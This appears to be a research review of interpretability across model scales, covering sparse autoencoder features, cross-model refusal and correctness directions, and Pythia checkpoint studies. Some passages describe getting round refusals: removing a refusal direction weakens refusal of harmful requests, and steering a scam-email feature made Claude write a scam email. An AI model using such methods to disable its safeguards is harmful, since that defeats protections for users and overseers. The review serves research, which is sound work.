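The Haiku entries are based on a small number of prompts that Anthropic's researchers chose. Llama 3 70B is the largest model here whose results outsiders can check.

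## Sparse autoencoder features, from small models to Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4

Anthropic built the attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku from the features of a transcoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder (SAE). In 2023 researchers tried SAEs on a one-layer transformer and two small Pythia models. By June 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI had trained them on Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4, both frontier models at the time. No other method in these cases went from tiny models to frontier ones so quickly. It is much less clear whether different models have the same features, or whether the features are more useful than simpler tools.

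### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A researcher learns very little from knowing that this neuron is active. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and a unit with a single meaning monosemantic.

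The usual explanation is that the features' directions overlap. The team at Anthropic first tried to prevent this by training models in which very few neurons are active at once. The neurons still mixed meanings, and a small calculation shows why. Suppose a model has one neuron, which is either on or off, and four equally common features, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron is on only for the first feature, the model gets that token right and guesses among three tokens the rest of the time. If the neuron is on for two features, the model always guesses between two tokens. The average losses are

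$$\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \ln 2 \approx 0.69$$

Training favours the mixed neuron because it gives the lower loss, so Bricken and colleagues left the model unchanged and looked for its features after training.

### How an SAE works

An SAE has an encoder, which decides how active each feature is, and a decoder, which rebuilds the original activations from those features. For an activation vector $x$, the activity of feature $i$ is

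$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i\cdot x + b_i)$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and $w_i$ and $b_i$ are learned. The decoder then computes

$$\hat x = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

where $d_i$ is the feature's direction, with length 1, and $b$ is a learned constant. Training minimises

$$\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i(x)$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty on the features' total activity. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.1 and the SAE can rebuild a vector from two features, with activities of 3 and 2 and an error of 0.40. The total is 0.90. Adding a third feature with an activity of 1 cuts the error to 0.35 but raises the total to 0.95, so training pushes the third feature's activity towards zero. The SAE therefore learns to rebuild each token's vector from a few features in a large dictionary.

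Nothing in this loss rewards features for making sense to people, so researchers have to check that separately. Bricken and colleagues set out five things to show about a feature:

- when it is active, the supposed concept is usually present (specificity)
- when the concept is present, the feature is usually active (sensitivity)
- changing it affects the model's output in a way that fits the concept
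- no single neuron does the same thing
- a similar feature exists in another model

Few features in any study have passed all five tests, because most concepts are hard to define precisely enough for a computer to check.

### The first results, in very small models

Bricken and colleagues worked on a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activation vectors and mostly studied one with 4,096. They chose a small model partly because a modest dictionary might cover everything in it.

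One of the features Bricken and colleagues found responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active, and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. Setting the feature to zero made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters. The neuron most correlated with the feature responds to a mixture of non-English languages, so someone who looked only at neurons would have missed it. Bricken and colleagues say they picked this feature, and a few others, because they were easy to test.

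Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues applied the method to Pythia 70M and 410M at about the same time, in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023). They scored features automatically by having a language model describe each one from texts on which it was active, then use the description to predict the feature's activity on other texts. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activity. The first five features in one layer scored between −0.11 and 0.57, so even in this small model many descriptions were poor.

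In the early layers, SAE features still scored much higher on average than neurons or the directions found by standard statistical methods. By layer 4 of Pythia 70M's six layers, one of those methods, independent component analysis, did about as well, and in the final layer the SAE had almost no advantage. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that later features may be harder to describe from the input text because they mainly affect the output.

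They also found that, on the name task in Pythia 410M, patching SAE features moved the model's predictions to those for a different name with fewer changes than patching principal components, the directions in which the activations vary most. This showed that the features affect the model's behaviour on a task the SAE was not trained for.

### Claude 3 Sonnet

Both 2023 studies left open whether SAEs would work on a model people use. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized model, two months after its release. They chose the residual stream at the middle layer because they expected to find the most abstract features there.

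| Dictionary size | Dead features | Live features, approximately |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 11.7 million |

A dead feature is one that was never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and together they explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The features may therefore have left out up to about a third of what the layer represents.

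Sonnet's features covered far more than those of the one-layer model, which mostly tracked particular tokens or broad topics. One responds to errors in code, including a misspelled variable, division by zero and an invalid argument. It responds to these errors in Python, C and Scheme but not to a typo in English prose. When Templeton and colleagues set this feature's activation to three times its normal maximum, Sonnet produced an error message for correct code. When they set it far below zero, Sonnet gave the output that faulty code would have produced without the error.

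Another feature responds to functions that add numbers. It is active on the name `bar` if the code defines `bar` as addition, even when `bar` only calls another function that does the adding. With this feature raised, Sonnet gave 3 as the output of a function that multiplies 1 by 2.

The features also responded to the same concept in different languages and in both text and images. The best known responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. On the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article, it was the most active feature, on average, in each of several languages, including Japanese, Russian and Greek. It also responds to pictures of the bridge, although Templeton and colleagues had trained the SAE only on text. When they set the feature to ten times its maximum activation, Sonnet described itself as the bridge.

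Templeton and colleagues also found features for deception, power-seeking, sycophancy, bias, security flaws in code and dangerous content. Anthropic described one that is active on scam emails. Claude normally refuses to write such an email, but it wrote one when researchers increased the feature's activation enough. Templeton and colleagues warn against concluding much from the existence of these features, because a model can represent the concept of lying without telling lies.

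Some of what was new here may come from the larger dictionaries and the deeper layer rather than from Sonnet's abilities. A 4,096-feature dictionary is too small to have a separate feature for each famous bridge. Later SAEs also found fairly abstract features in small open models, such as features for known and unknown names in Gemma 2 2B.

### How well the labels fit

Templeton and colleagues checked how specific features were to their labels by asking Claude 3 Opus to rate how well a text matched a feature's label, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). Texts that activated a feature strongly nearly always got high ratings, but texts that activated it weakly often did not. The researchers argue that this matters little because strong activations affect the model most.

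*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that, by Anthropic's own scale, the median text that activates the Golden Gate feature is irrelevant to the bridge. The label fits the feature's strongest activations, and the best-known steering test set the feature to ten times the highest value it had reached. The evidence that strong activation indicates the bridge still stands, but a monitor that responded whenever a safety feature was slightly active would raise mostly false alarms.

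Sensitivity was harder to measure, and Templeton and colleagues mostly left it to later work. This gap is serious for safety because a deception feature is of limited use if it misses many cases of deception.

The steering tests in the main study were individual demonstrations. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) followed them with measurements of social bias in Claude 3 Sonnet. Moderate steering could change the targeted bias without much harm to the model's general ability, but some features also changed biases unrelated to their labels. The inputs that activate a feature are therefore an imperfect guide to the effects of steering it.

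### GPT-2 small and GPT-4

In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI studied both GPT-2 small and GPT-4. They dropped the penalty for using features, which causes shrinkage, meaning that training makes every active feature weaker than it should be. Instead, they kept only the $k$ most active features for each token and set the rest to zero. They also found ways to prevent dead features, which no longer activate. Up to 90% of a dictionary's features died in some tests without these methods, compared with only 7% of the 16 million features in the GPT-4 dictionary, which was trained with them.

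Reconstruction error fell smoothly and predictably as dictionaries grew, so researchers can use small SAEs to plan a large one. But within the GPT-4 family, larger models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error, and their error fell more slowly as the dictionary grew. Training an SAE on a larger model therefore takes more compute, because each activation vector is longer and the dictionary needs more features.

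Whether the GPT-4 dictionary is any good depends heavily on the measure. A common one compares the model's loss with the reconstruction in place to its loss when researchers set the whole residual stream to zero:

$$\frac{L_{\text{zero}}-L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{zero}}-L_{\text{original}}}$$

On this measure, the GPT-4 SAE scored 98.2%. But replacing the residual stream with zeros raises the loss so much that almost any reconstruction scores well. If the original loss were 2 and the loss with zeros 12, an SAE that raised the loss to 2.18 would score 98.2%. Gao and colleagues preferred to estimate how much training compute a model with the same loss would have needed. By that standard, GPT-4 with the reconstruction in place was equivalent to a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. Loss falls slowly as compute grows, so this does not mean that GPT-4 lost 90% of its ability, but the SAE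 did miss improvements that had taken most of the training compute to achieve.

Gao and colleagues ran several of their finer tests only on GPT-2 small. In one, they removed single features and counted how many possible next tokens changed noticeably in score. Features had more specific effects than single numbers in the residual stream: removing a feature affected the equivalent of 10–14% of tokens, compared with 60% for a single number. They also warn that automatic scores can be misleadingly high. One feature was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", yet the much broader description "stop" scored highly. They thought many features still responded to more than one thing, "especially in GPT-4".

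The method carried over to both frontier models at level one, since researchers could train the dictionaries and many features made sense. The quality of the results is harder to compare across model sizes because the teams reported different measures and each could inspect only a tiny share of its features.

### Whether the same neurons and features recur

A method can work in every model but find different things in each. The simplest way to test for this is to train the same model several times from different random starting points. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared every pair of neurons across five GPT-2 models on 100 million tokens. Only 1–5% of neurons had counterparts in the other models that were consistently active on the same inputs. That would be roughly 370 to 1,840 of the 36,864 MLP neurons in a model the size of GPT-2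 small.

These few neurons were unusually easy to interpret. Some switch off attention heads, and others make the model more or less certain of the next token. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) later followed five GPT-2 models through training and found that over 80% of universal neurons stayed universal from one stage to the next. Removing these neurons significantly raised the loss. But a neuron picked at random in GPT-2 will almost certainly not appear in another version of GPT-2.

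If neurons mix features in arbitrary ways, features might recur across models even where neurons don't. Bricken and colleagues found some support for this when they trained a second one-layer transformer from a different starting point. Its dictionary had an Arabic-script feature whose activity had a correlation of 0.91 with that of the Arabic-script feature from the first transformer. Michael Lan and colleagues have since matched SAE features across different language models by their activity, and reported that the matched features' directions are arranged in substantially similar ways.

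In their survey, Barez and colleagues, including Lan, are cautious about this kind of evidence. They distinguish weak universality, in which models carry out similar computations, from strong universality, in which their internal representations also converge. They consider the weak version better supported. The evidence for the strong version comes largely from similarity measures like the one Lan and colleagues used, and recent studies have found such results fragile.

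Another problem is that the features an SAE finds depend on its random starting point as well as on the model and data. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained SAEs on the same model and data, changing only the starting point. For one large dictionary trained on Llama 3 8B, two runs shared only about 30% of their features. Barez and colleagues report more generally that runs often share fewer than 50%, and that common features with clear meanings tend to be stable while rare ones vary.

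This limits what any comparison between models can show. If two dictionaries for the same model share only half their features, two dictionaries for different models are unlikely to share more. A 40% match rate between Gemma and Llama might therefore mean that the models are nearly as alike as the method can detect. A match is more informative than a failure to find one, which is only weak evidence that the second model lacks the feature, because another SAE might have found it.

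Barez and colleagues put this instability down to the random starting point, chance in the training process and the order of the data. They also describe three separate problems, each of which makes dictionaries harder to compare:

- **Splitting.** A larger dictionary may replace one feature for "bank" with separate ones for investment banks and river banks. Neither dictionary is wrong.
- **Absorption.** A feature for words that start with S may stay silent on "short" because a feature for "short" has taken over that part of its job. This saves the SAE one active feature, but it leaves a hole in the more general one.
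- **Ambiguity.** When the directions in a dictionary overlap heavily, different sparse combinations can produce the same activations, and the loss gives no reason to prefer one.

Ambiguity is the most fundamental of these problems, since more training data would not remove it. Some researchers now train the language model together with the SAE and force the directions to be nearly perpendicular, which makes the combination of directions unique. But this changes the model under study and is hardly practical for examining a finished frontier model.

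### Comparisons with linear probes

By 2025 researchers had begun to ask whether SAEs were better than simpler tools at a practical task. The main rival was the linear probe, which researchers fit to labelled examples of a concept. It finds one direction $w$ in the activations and estimates the probability that the concept is present as

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot x + c)}}$$

Probes take very little compute, but the researcher has to know the concept in advance and collect examples of it.

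In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a comparison of linear probes and SAE-based classifiers on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Both were trained to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, and were also tested on types of prompt absent from the training examples. Linear probes did almost perfectly on both familiar and unfamiliar types. Classifiers that used a single SAE feature couldn't fit even the training examples. With about 20 features they did well on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones, which matter most for a safety monitor. Training the SAE on chat data closed about half the gap with linear probes. The result contributed to the team's decision to put less effort into SAEs.

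Two other studies from early 2025 reached similar conclusions. Subhash Kantamneni, Joshua Engels and colleagues compared SAE-based probes with ordinary methods on 113 datasets, under conditions chosen to favour SAEs, such as scarce or mislabelled examples. SAEs won on some datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods gave no consistent improvement. *AxBench*, a benchmark for Gemma 2 2B and 9B, tested detection and steering, and SAEs were not competitive at either. The difference between the average activations with and without a concept was among the best detectors, and asking for the desired behaviour in the prompt steered best.

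Absorption is one plausible reason. A feature that misses "short" is a bad detector of words that start with S, and a feature for harmful requests might miss some cases in a similar way. Another is lost information, since an SAE-based classifier can use only what the dictionary kept, while a probe can use everything in the activations.

All of these comparisons used small open models, so the failures may or may not carry over to frontier models. The closest evidence from a frontier model is in the OpenAI study. Gao and colleagues took 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as recognising sentiment or language, and found the single GPT-4 feature that did best on each. These features beat the best single numbers in the residual stream. But a linear probe combines all the numbers at once and is a much stronger baseline, so the test doesn't show whether SAEs would do worse than probes in GPT-4,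 as they did in Gemma. GPT-4's dictionary loses information, which gives some reason to expect that they would.

### The replies

Defenders of SAEs reply that these comparisons test them on the wrong task. Barez and colleagues point out that SAEs are meant for discovery, when nobody knows which concepts a model represents. They agree that probes are the more direct tool for a concept researchers have already chosen. But researchers could not have trained a probe for Sonnet's addition feature, for example, without first thinking to look for it.

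This is a fair reply, but it makes the method's value harder to measure, because a discovery counts only if someone confirms it by other means, and the first step is often to build a probe. It also leaves in doubt the hope that the features are a model's own basic units, since a complete list of those units should have been good for detection too.

Another reply is that SAEs keep improving. Newer versions learn a separate threshold for each feature, or set a shared limit on active features across many tokens. They reconstruct activations more accurately, but Barez and colleagues report that such gains do not reliably improve results on practical tasks. They recommend that researchers report how stable features are across training runs with different starting points, compare SAEs with simpler methods, and describe an SAE's dictionary of features as one valid approximation among several.

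### SAEs and their successors in 2026

Frontier labs have moved much of their published feature research to methods related to SAEs. Anthropic's attribution graphs and part of Gemma Scope 2 use transcoders. Crosscoders learn one dictionary for several layers or for two models. Barez and colleagues describe two-model crosscoders as the current approach to comparing two models' features, for example before and after further training.

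These methods still assume that a few features from a dictionary can describe what a model is doing. Some researchers have dropped that assumption and instead train a language model to read another model's activations and describe them in words. This approach has also had mixed results. Barez and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which such tools did not help AI agents predict a model's behaviour any better than reading its transcripts did.

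Ordinary SAEs are still widely used outside those laboratories. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey from October, cites work that uses them to remove knowledge from models, strengthen refusals and improve document search.

### Levels reached

| Level | Largest model | What held |
|---|---|---|
| The method works | Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 (frontier at the time, 2024) | Dictionaries with millions of interpretable features, though with much information missing in GPT-4's |
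| The same kind of feature exists | Claude 3 Sonnet | Features with clearer meanings than neurons, and effects on the output when researchers change them |
| The same explanation holds | A one-layer transformer, for the Arabic-script feature | The matching feature in a second version responds to the same text and has the same effect |
| The same numbers hold | None | The share of dead features, the dictionary size needed and the reconstruction quality all vary |

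The worse performance of SAEs against linear probes has been shown up to 9 billion parameters, in Gemma 2.

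## Directions for refusal, correctness and sentiment in models of 1 to 72 billion parameters

The simple tools that matched or beat SAEs on Gemma work with single directions in a model's activations. Finding one takes a few dozen labelled prompts and no dictionary, so researchers can test directions in many models. In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) took directions found in one model and tried them in another, across 110 pairs of models.

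### How researchers find and test a direction

The simplest method is to subtract two averages. Researchers run the model on two sets of prompts, such as harmful and harmless requests, and record the residual stream at the last token of each prompt, usually around the middle layers. The direction is

$$r = \bar x_{\text{harmful}} - \bar x_{\text{harmless}}$$

Suppose the residual stream held only two numbers, which averaged (5, 1) on harmful requests and (2, 1) on harmless ones. Then $r$ is (3, 0), because the averages differ only in the first number.

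A direction can be used to read a model or to steer it. Reading means measuring how far an activation lies along the direction. In the example, the midpoint between the two averages is 3.5, so an activation of (4, 7) counts as harmful. Steering means adding a multiple of the direction to the residual stream while the model writes its answer. If the model then declines a harmless request, the direction affects refusal. Reading can't show this, because a model may represent a property without acting on it. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) found that the best directions for steering were closer to the plain difference of averages than the best directions for reading were.

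### One direction for refusal, or several

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, tested 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. They computed a separate direction for each model, and that single direction largely governed refusal. Adding it made the models refuse harmless instructions, and removing it weakened their refusal of harmful ones.

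Later work limits this finding to certain kinds of refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed directions for 11 kinds, including refusals for safety and refusals of requests that are too vague. The directions differed, but steering with any of them had much the same effect. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) studied refusal in general contexts, beyond safety, in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B, and found that even five directions together did not capture it.

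The right label for a direction also depends on how strongly researchers apply it. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steers a model on four tasks, each at a different strength. "The refusal direction" is therefore shorthand for a vector that produces refusals at the strengths and on the prompts tested.

### Carrying a direction into another model

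Armstrong and colleagues used 11 chat models with 1 to 72 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Phi and Mistral families. Any model can be the source of a direction and any other model the target, which gives 110 ordered pairs.

Like an SAE, a direction can't be used directly in an unrelated model. The researchers therefore ran both models on the same prompts and used ridge regression, a linear regression with a penalty on large weights, to predict the target's residual stream from the source's:

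$$M(x) = (x-\mu_X)W + \mu_Y$$

Here $\mu_X$ and $\mu_Y$ are the two models' average activations and $W$ is the learned matrix. The regression used prompts with no labels marking requests as harmful or harmless. To transfer a direction, the researchers applied $M$ to the source model's activations for the two sets of prompts, averaged the results for each set, and took the difference between the two averages.

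They carried three tools:

- **Refusal.** The direction comes from 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. The test adds it in the target and counts refusals of 64 other harmless requests.
- **Correctness.** The direction is the activation for the right answer minus the average for the wrong ones, averaged over 50 questions. The test picks the answer that lies furthest along it, on the ARC science questions and on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.
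- **Sentiment.** The direction comes from 50 positive and 50 negative film reviews, and the test is to classify 500 others.

For refusal and correctness, the measure is recovery, the share of the effect of the target's own tool that the carried tool reproduces:

$$R = \frac{E_{\text{carried}}-E_0}{E_{\text{native}}-E_0}$$

$E_0$ is the result with no tool. For example, the targets refused an average of 2% of harmless requests without steering. At one steering strength, they refused an average of 66% with their own directions and 45% with a direction carried through a map fitted on ordinary questions, so recovery is (45 − 2)/(66 − 2), or 67%. The main results use, for each target, the lowest strength at which its own direction made it refuse half of the harmless requests.

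| Data used to fit the map | Refusal, recovery | ARC, recovery | TruthfulQA, recovery | Sentiment, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,400 ordinary questions | 54% | 16% | 77% | 81.7% |
| The same, plus task prompts | 102% | 88% | 98% | 89.6% |
| The same, plus similar prompts from other datasets | 88% | 73% | 82% | 88.6% |
| Mathematics word problems only | 2% | −66% | 15% | 57.5% |
| Control: a random direction, carried through the first map | 0% | −149% | −3% | 47.5% |

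The targets' own sentiment probes averaged 89.5%. A negative recovery means that choosing answers with the carried direction was less accurate than choosing them by the target's ordinary probabilities. Random directions created in the target itself recovered 1% of refusal. The refusal figures cover 100 pairs because Mistral 7B refused only 9% of harmful requests to begin with and could not serve as a target.

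For refusal, the task prompts were 256 harmful and 256 harmless requests, but 16 of each worked just as well on average. In one example, the researchers used a map built from ordinary questions to transfer Qwen2.5 7B's refusal direction to Llama 3.1 70B. Steered with that direction, Llama answered normally when asked to name three jobs related to computer programming. After the researchers added task prompts to the map, Llama replied to the same request that it couldn't help.

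Model size and family made little difference to how well refusal directions transferred once the map had task prompts. The direction from Llama 3.2 1B recovered 101% in Llama 3.1 70B, a model 70 times as large, and the direction from the 70B model recovered 96% in the 1B model. The average was 102% both within families and across them. These figures depend on the strength at which the direction is applied, so a figure above 100% doesn't mean that transferred directions are better than native ones. Over the full range of strengths, measured with one random draw of prompts, recovery was 95%.

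### Why a map's training data matters

A linear map can learn how a direction translates to the target only if its training prompts vary along that direction. Mathematics problems hardly vary along the direction that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. A regression trained on them therefore has almost no data on how that direction appears in the target, and its penalty pushes that part of the map towards zero.

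Armstrong and colleagues turn this into a coverage score, the share of the direction's length that survives:

$$c = \frac{\lVert rS\rVert}{\lVert r\rVert}$$

The matrix $S$ shrinks a component of $r$ more when the training prompts vary less along it. Suppose $r$ is (0.8, 0.6), and the prompts vary a lot along the first axis but not at all along the second. $S$ then leaves only (0.8, 0), so $c$ is 0.8, and the carried direction is about 37 degrees off even if the two models otherwise correspond perfectly. They prove a general limit on this error for any two models whose activations correspond linearly on the prompts.

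For refusal, average coverage was 0.46 for the map from mathematics problems, 0.88 for the map from ordinary questions, and 0.995 for the map with task prompts. Over 3,500 runs, refusal recovery averaged 99% when coverage was at least 0.95 and 4% when it was below 0.8.

The map built from ordinary questions recovered only 16% of the gain on ARC, even though 600 of those questions came from ARC, so covering the right topic isn't enough. The correctness direction is applied to a question followed by a possible answer, whereas the map was built from questions alone.

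The same account explains the group's earlier finding that maps between models fail on new subjects. A map fitted on one subject predicted the target model's activations on another subject worse than guessing that other subject's average activation. A single map fitted on all nine subjects did about as well on each subject as a map fitted on that subject alone.

Coverage is less useful for predicting which models will match. Among refusal pairs whose maps all used ordinary questions, coverage had almost no correlation with recovery (−0.05), even though average recovery ranged from 12% when Qwen2.5 7B was the target to 81% when it was Gemma 2 2B.

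### How much the refusal result shows

Armstrong and colleagues interpret the refusal result as evidence that the mechanism corresponds across models. This interpretation seems too strong. A map fitted on harmful and harmless requests is trained on the target's activations for both, including how they differ. It can reproduce that difference from any source model whose activations also differ between the two kinds of request, whether or not the source model uses that difference to refuse.

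Mistral 7B seldom refuses, and even its own refusal direction made it refuse only 20% of harmless requests. But when that direction was mapped into another model, it recovered at least 67% of the effect of the target's own direction in every run that used the full set of task prompts. The models may therefore share a representation of harmfulness but differ in how they turn it into a refusal. The 54% recovery with maps fitted on ordinary questions is lower but arguably better evidence of a deeper similarity, because those maps were fitted without a set of harmful requests and random directions carried through them had no effect.

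Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that carrying over a refusal direction also saves no work. Running the target on 16 harmful and 16 harmless requests is enough to compute its own direction, which recovers 97%. The method is more useful for the other two tools. A sentiment probe carried over with ten unlabelled reviews was 9 percentage points more accurate than one built in the target from ten labelled reviews, and the carried ARC direction was about as useful as 25 labelled questions.

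The paper's title is broader than its evidence, which covers only directions and a linear probe. Armstrong and colleagues say that SAE features and circuits may need a different kind of map.

### Two less favourable studies

Syed (2026), in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, studied a different direction in four models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. Syed trained each model to write insecure code, which can make a model misbehave on unrelated requests, and counted how many of its answers to 115 prompts contained unwanted code. The direction was the average activation after this training minus the average before it.

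Subtracting a model's own direction reduced the count by 21 to 51 answers. In three of the four models, random directions of the same length had almost no effect, and in Gemma the result depended on the random draw. Syed then mapped 12 directions between models. Six of them reduced the count, by 13 to 46 answers, but each time a random direction of the same length had at least half the effect. Syed concludes that mapped directions disrupt the target generally and don't correct the specific problem.

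Poor coverage is not an obvious explanation, because Syed used the same 115 prompts to find the directions and fit the maps. The strength of the intervention may matter more. A random vector had little effect in Qwen when it was as long as Qwen's own direction, but a large effect when it was as long as the direction mapped from Gemma. The mapped direction was probably longer, then, and adding a long enough vector in any direction can disturb a model. Armstrong and colleagues gave every direction the same length within a given target. They also tested whether steering could produce a particular behaviour, which is much less likely to happen by accident than stopping one.

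Agarwal's *Cross-Architecture Steering Transfer in Language Models* (2026), as Armstrong and colleagues summarise it, suggests that steering with carried directions works for most concepts in models above about 1.7 billion parameters and gets worse below that. Armstrong and colleagues' own refusal results do not fit this pattern, since their two smallest targets, with 1 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, recovered 97% and 102%. Their ARC results fit it better. With task prompts, directions from the two smallest sources recovered between −25% and 89%, depending on the target, while those from all larger sources recovered at least 86%. Neither small model's own direction helped it much on ARC, so there was little benefit to carry over to other models.

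Agarwal's evidence is also thin. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) covers 20 ordered pairs drawn from five models. Directions carried over from another model succeeded in 71.0% of cases, compared with 68.0% for the target model's own directions and 65.7% for a baseline. The difference between the carried directions and the target's own was not statistically significant.

*VERS* (2026) also studied a larger model, but only within the Qwen3 family. It took a direction for shorter reasoning from Qwen3 1.7B and mapped it into three larger Qwen3 models, the largest with 235 billion parameters. This made their outputs 30–35% shorter, while random directions mapped in the same way made them longer. The test questions were so easy for the larger models that the results don't show whether the reasoning got worse.

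### Levels reached

| Level | Largest model | What held |
|---|---|---|
| The method works | Qwen2.5 72B for refusal, correctness and sentiment, and Qwen3 235B for shorter reasoning | Directions found in small models worked in larger ones, given suitable data for the map |
| The same kind of feature exists | Qwen2.5 72B | A direction that induces refusal, though only weakly in Mistral 7B |
| The same explanation holds | Qwen2.5 72B, in part | One direction largely governs refusal of harmful requests, but other refusals need several |
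| The same numbers hold | None | The strength needed to induce refusal varied eightfold between models, and Qwen2.5 72B's direction worked only at a later layer |

None of these studies tested a frontier model. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B were both released in 2024. Fitting a map to a closed model would again require access to its activations.

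## Training dynamics seen in the Pythia checkpoints

The studies of refusal directions examined finished models, as did most of the circuit studies. Researchers can't tell from a finished model when a mechanism formed, what it replaced, or whether it would form again if the developer repeated the training. Checkpoints can help answer these questions. In Pythia 160M, for instance, they revealed a name mover that lost its role early in training while the model kept doing the task. Checkpoints can also rule out explanations, because a component that forms after a behaviour first appears can't have caused it.

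Checkpoints also let researchers test whether a small or half-trained model predicts anything about a large, finished one.

### Predicting what the largest model memorises

Before paying for a full training run, a developer may want to know whether the model will memorise personal data in its training text. *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues, 2023) tested whether smaller Pythia models or early checkpoints could predict what Pythia 12B would memorise. A passage counted as memorised if the model, given the passage's first 32 tokens, produced the next 32 exactly.

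Precision is the share of passages memorised by the smaller or earlier model that the finished 12B model also memorised. Recall is the share of passages memorised by the finished 12B model that the smaller or earlier model also memorised. The compute column is a rough estimate from the number of parameters and the amount of training text.

| Model used to predict | Share of the 12B model's training compute | Precision | Recall |
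|---|---|---|---|
| 70M, finished | 0.6% | 0.956 | 0.197 |
| 160M, finished | 1.3% | 0.948 | 0.289 |
| 410M, finished | 3% | 0.940 | 0.401 |
| 1B, finished | 8% | 0.931 | 0.512 |
| 1.4B, finished | 12% | 0.926 | 0.554 |
| 2.8B, finished | 23% | 0.909 | 0.658 |
| 6.9B, finished | 58% | 0.884 | 0.795 |
| 12B, early checkpoint | 16% | 0.918 | 0.500 |
| 12B, later checkpoint | 45% | 0.913 | 0.641 |
| 12B, later checkpoint | 58% | 0.911 | 0.711 |
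| 12B, late checkpoint | 86% | 0.943 | 0.916 |

If the 12B model memorised 1,000 passages, the 70M model would memorise about 206, including 197 of the same ones. A developer who finds a sensitive passage among the 206 can be almost certain that the large model will memorise it. But the small model would miss the other 803, so its failure to memorise a passage is only weak evidence that the large model won't. For this reason, Biderman and colleagues care mostly about recall, the share of the large model's memorised passages that the small model also memorises, and they advise against using much smaller models to predict memorisation.

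Early checkpoints do no better for the same compute. With 58% of the budget, the finished 6.9B model catches 80% of the memorised passages and the unfinished 12B model 71%. Above about a tenth of the full budget, the best predictor was generally the smallest model that could use up the compute. (An earlier draft of the paper reported much higher recall for the checkpoints because of an error in the analysis code, so older citations may give the wrong figures.)

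The experiment used only Pythia, including the versions trained on deduplicated text, and it ignored what the passages were about, which might help predict memorisation. *A Multi-Perspective Analysis of Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) trained a separate transformer to predict memorisation from context, and reports that memorisation was easier to predict in larger models.

The large model evidently memorises nearly everything the small one does, and much more. This fits the hypothesis in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) that models learn separate pieces of knowledge and skill in order of usefulness, and that larger models get further down the same list. If so, a small model would be a good guide to what a larger model learns first, but not to what it learns after that.

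"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" gives tentative evidence from Pythia for its hypothesis that models learn skills in discrete units. Average loss followed a power law in model size for the first six models, but the seventh, Pythia 6.9B, departed from the trend and was left out of the slope measurement. On most individual tokens, loss improved at several model sizes rather than in one jump, so if the hypothesis is right, most predictions must draw on several skills at once.

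### Fifty training runs

EleutherAI originally trained each Pythia model once on each version of the Pile, so a finding in Pythia 410M could be an accident of one run. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added nine runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, making 50 runs with the five originals. Each run has its own random seed, which determines the initial weights and how the training documents are shuffled and packed together.

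Average scores on multiple-choice tests were nearly the same across the runs of a given size. Individual answers were not. van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between runs with Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of questions on which two models give the same answer, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. If two models agree on 62.5% of four-option questions, where chance agreement is 25%, kappa is 0.5. The runs reached a kappa of about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. Two runs with equal accuracy can therefore differ on many questions, which is a reason for caution when studying a mechanism on a handful of prompts in a single model.

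The team also trained probes to read seven kinds of information from the models' activations, including parts of speech, names and sentiment. The probes began to improve around step 1,000 and came close to their final scores by step 10,000. The score curves for different model sizes had an average correlation of 0.99, and the team concludes that small models strongly indicate how larger ones will develop. But two curves that rise and flatten together correlate almost perfectly even if one ends far higher, and the larger models did end with more information. The largest model tested had only 410 million parameters.

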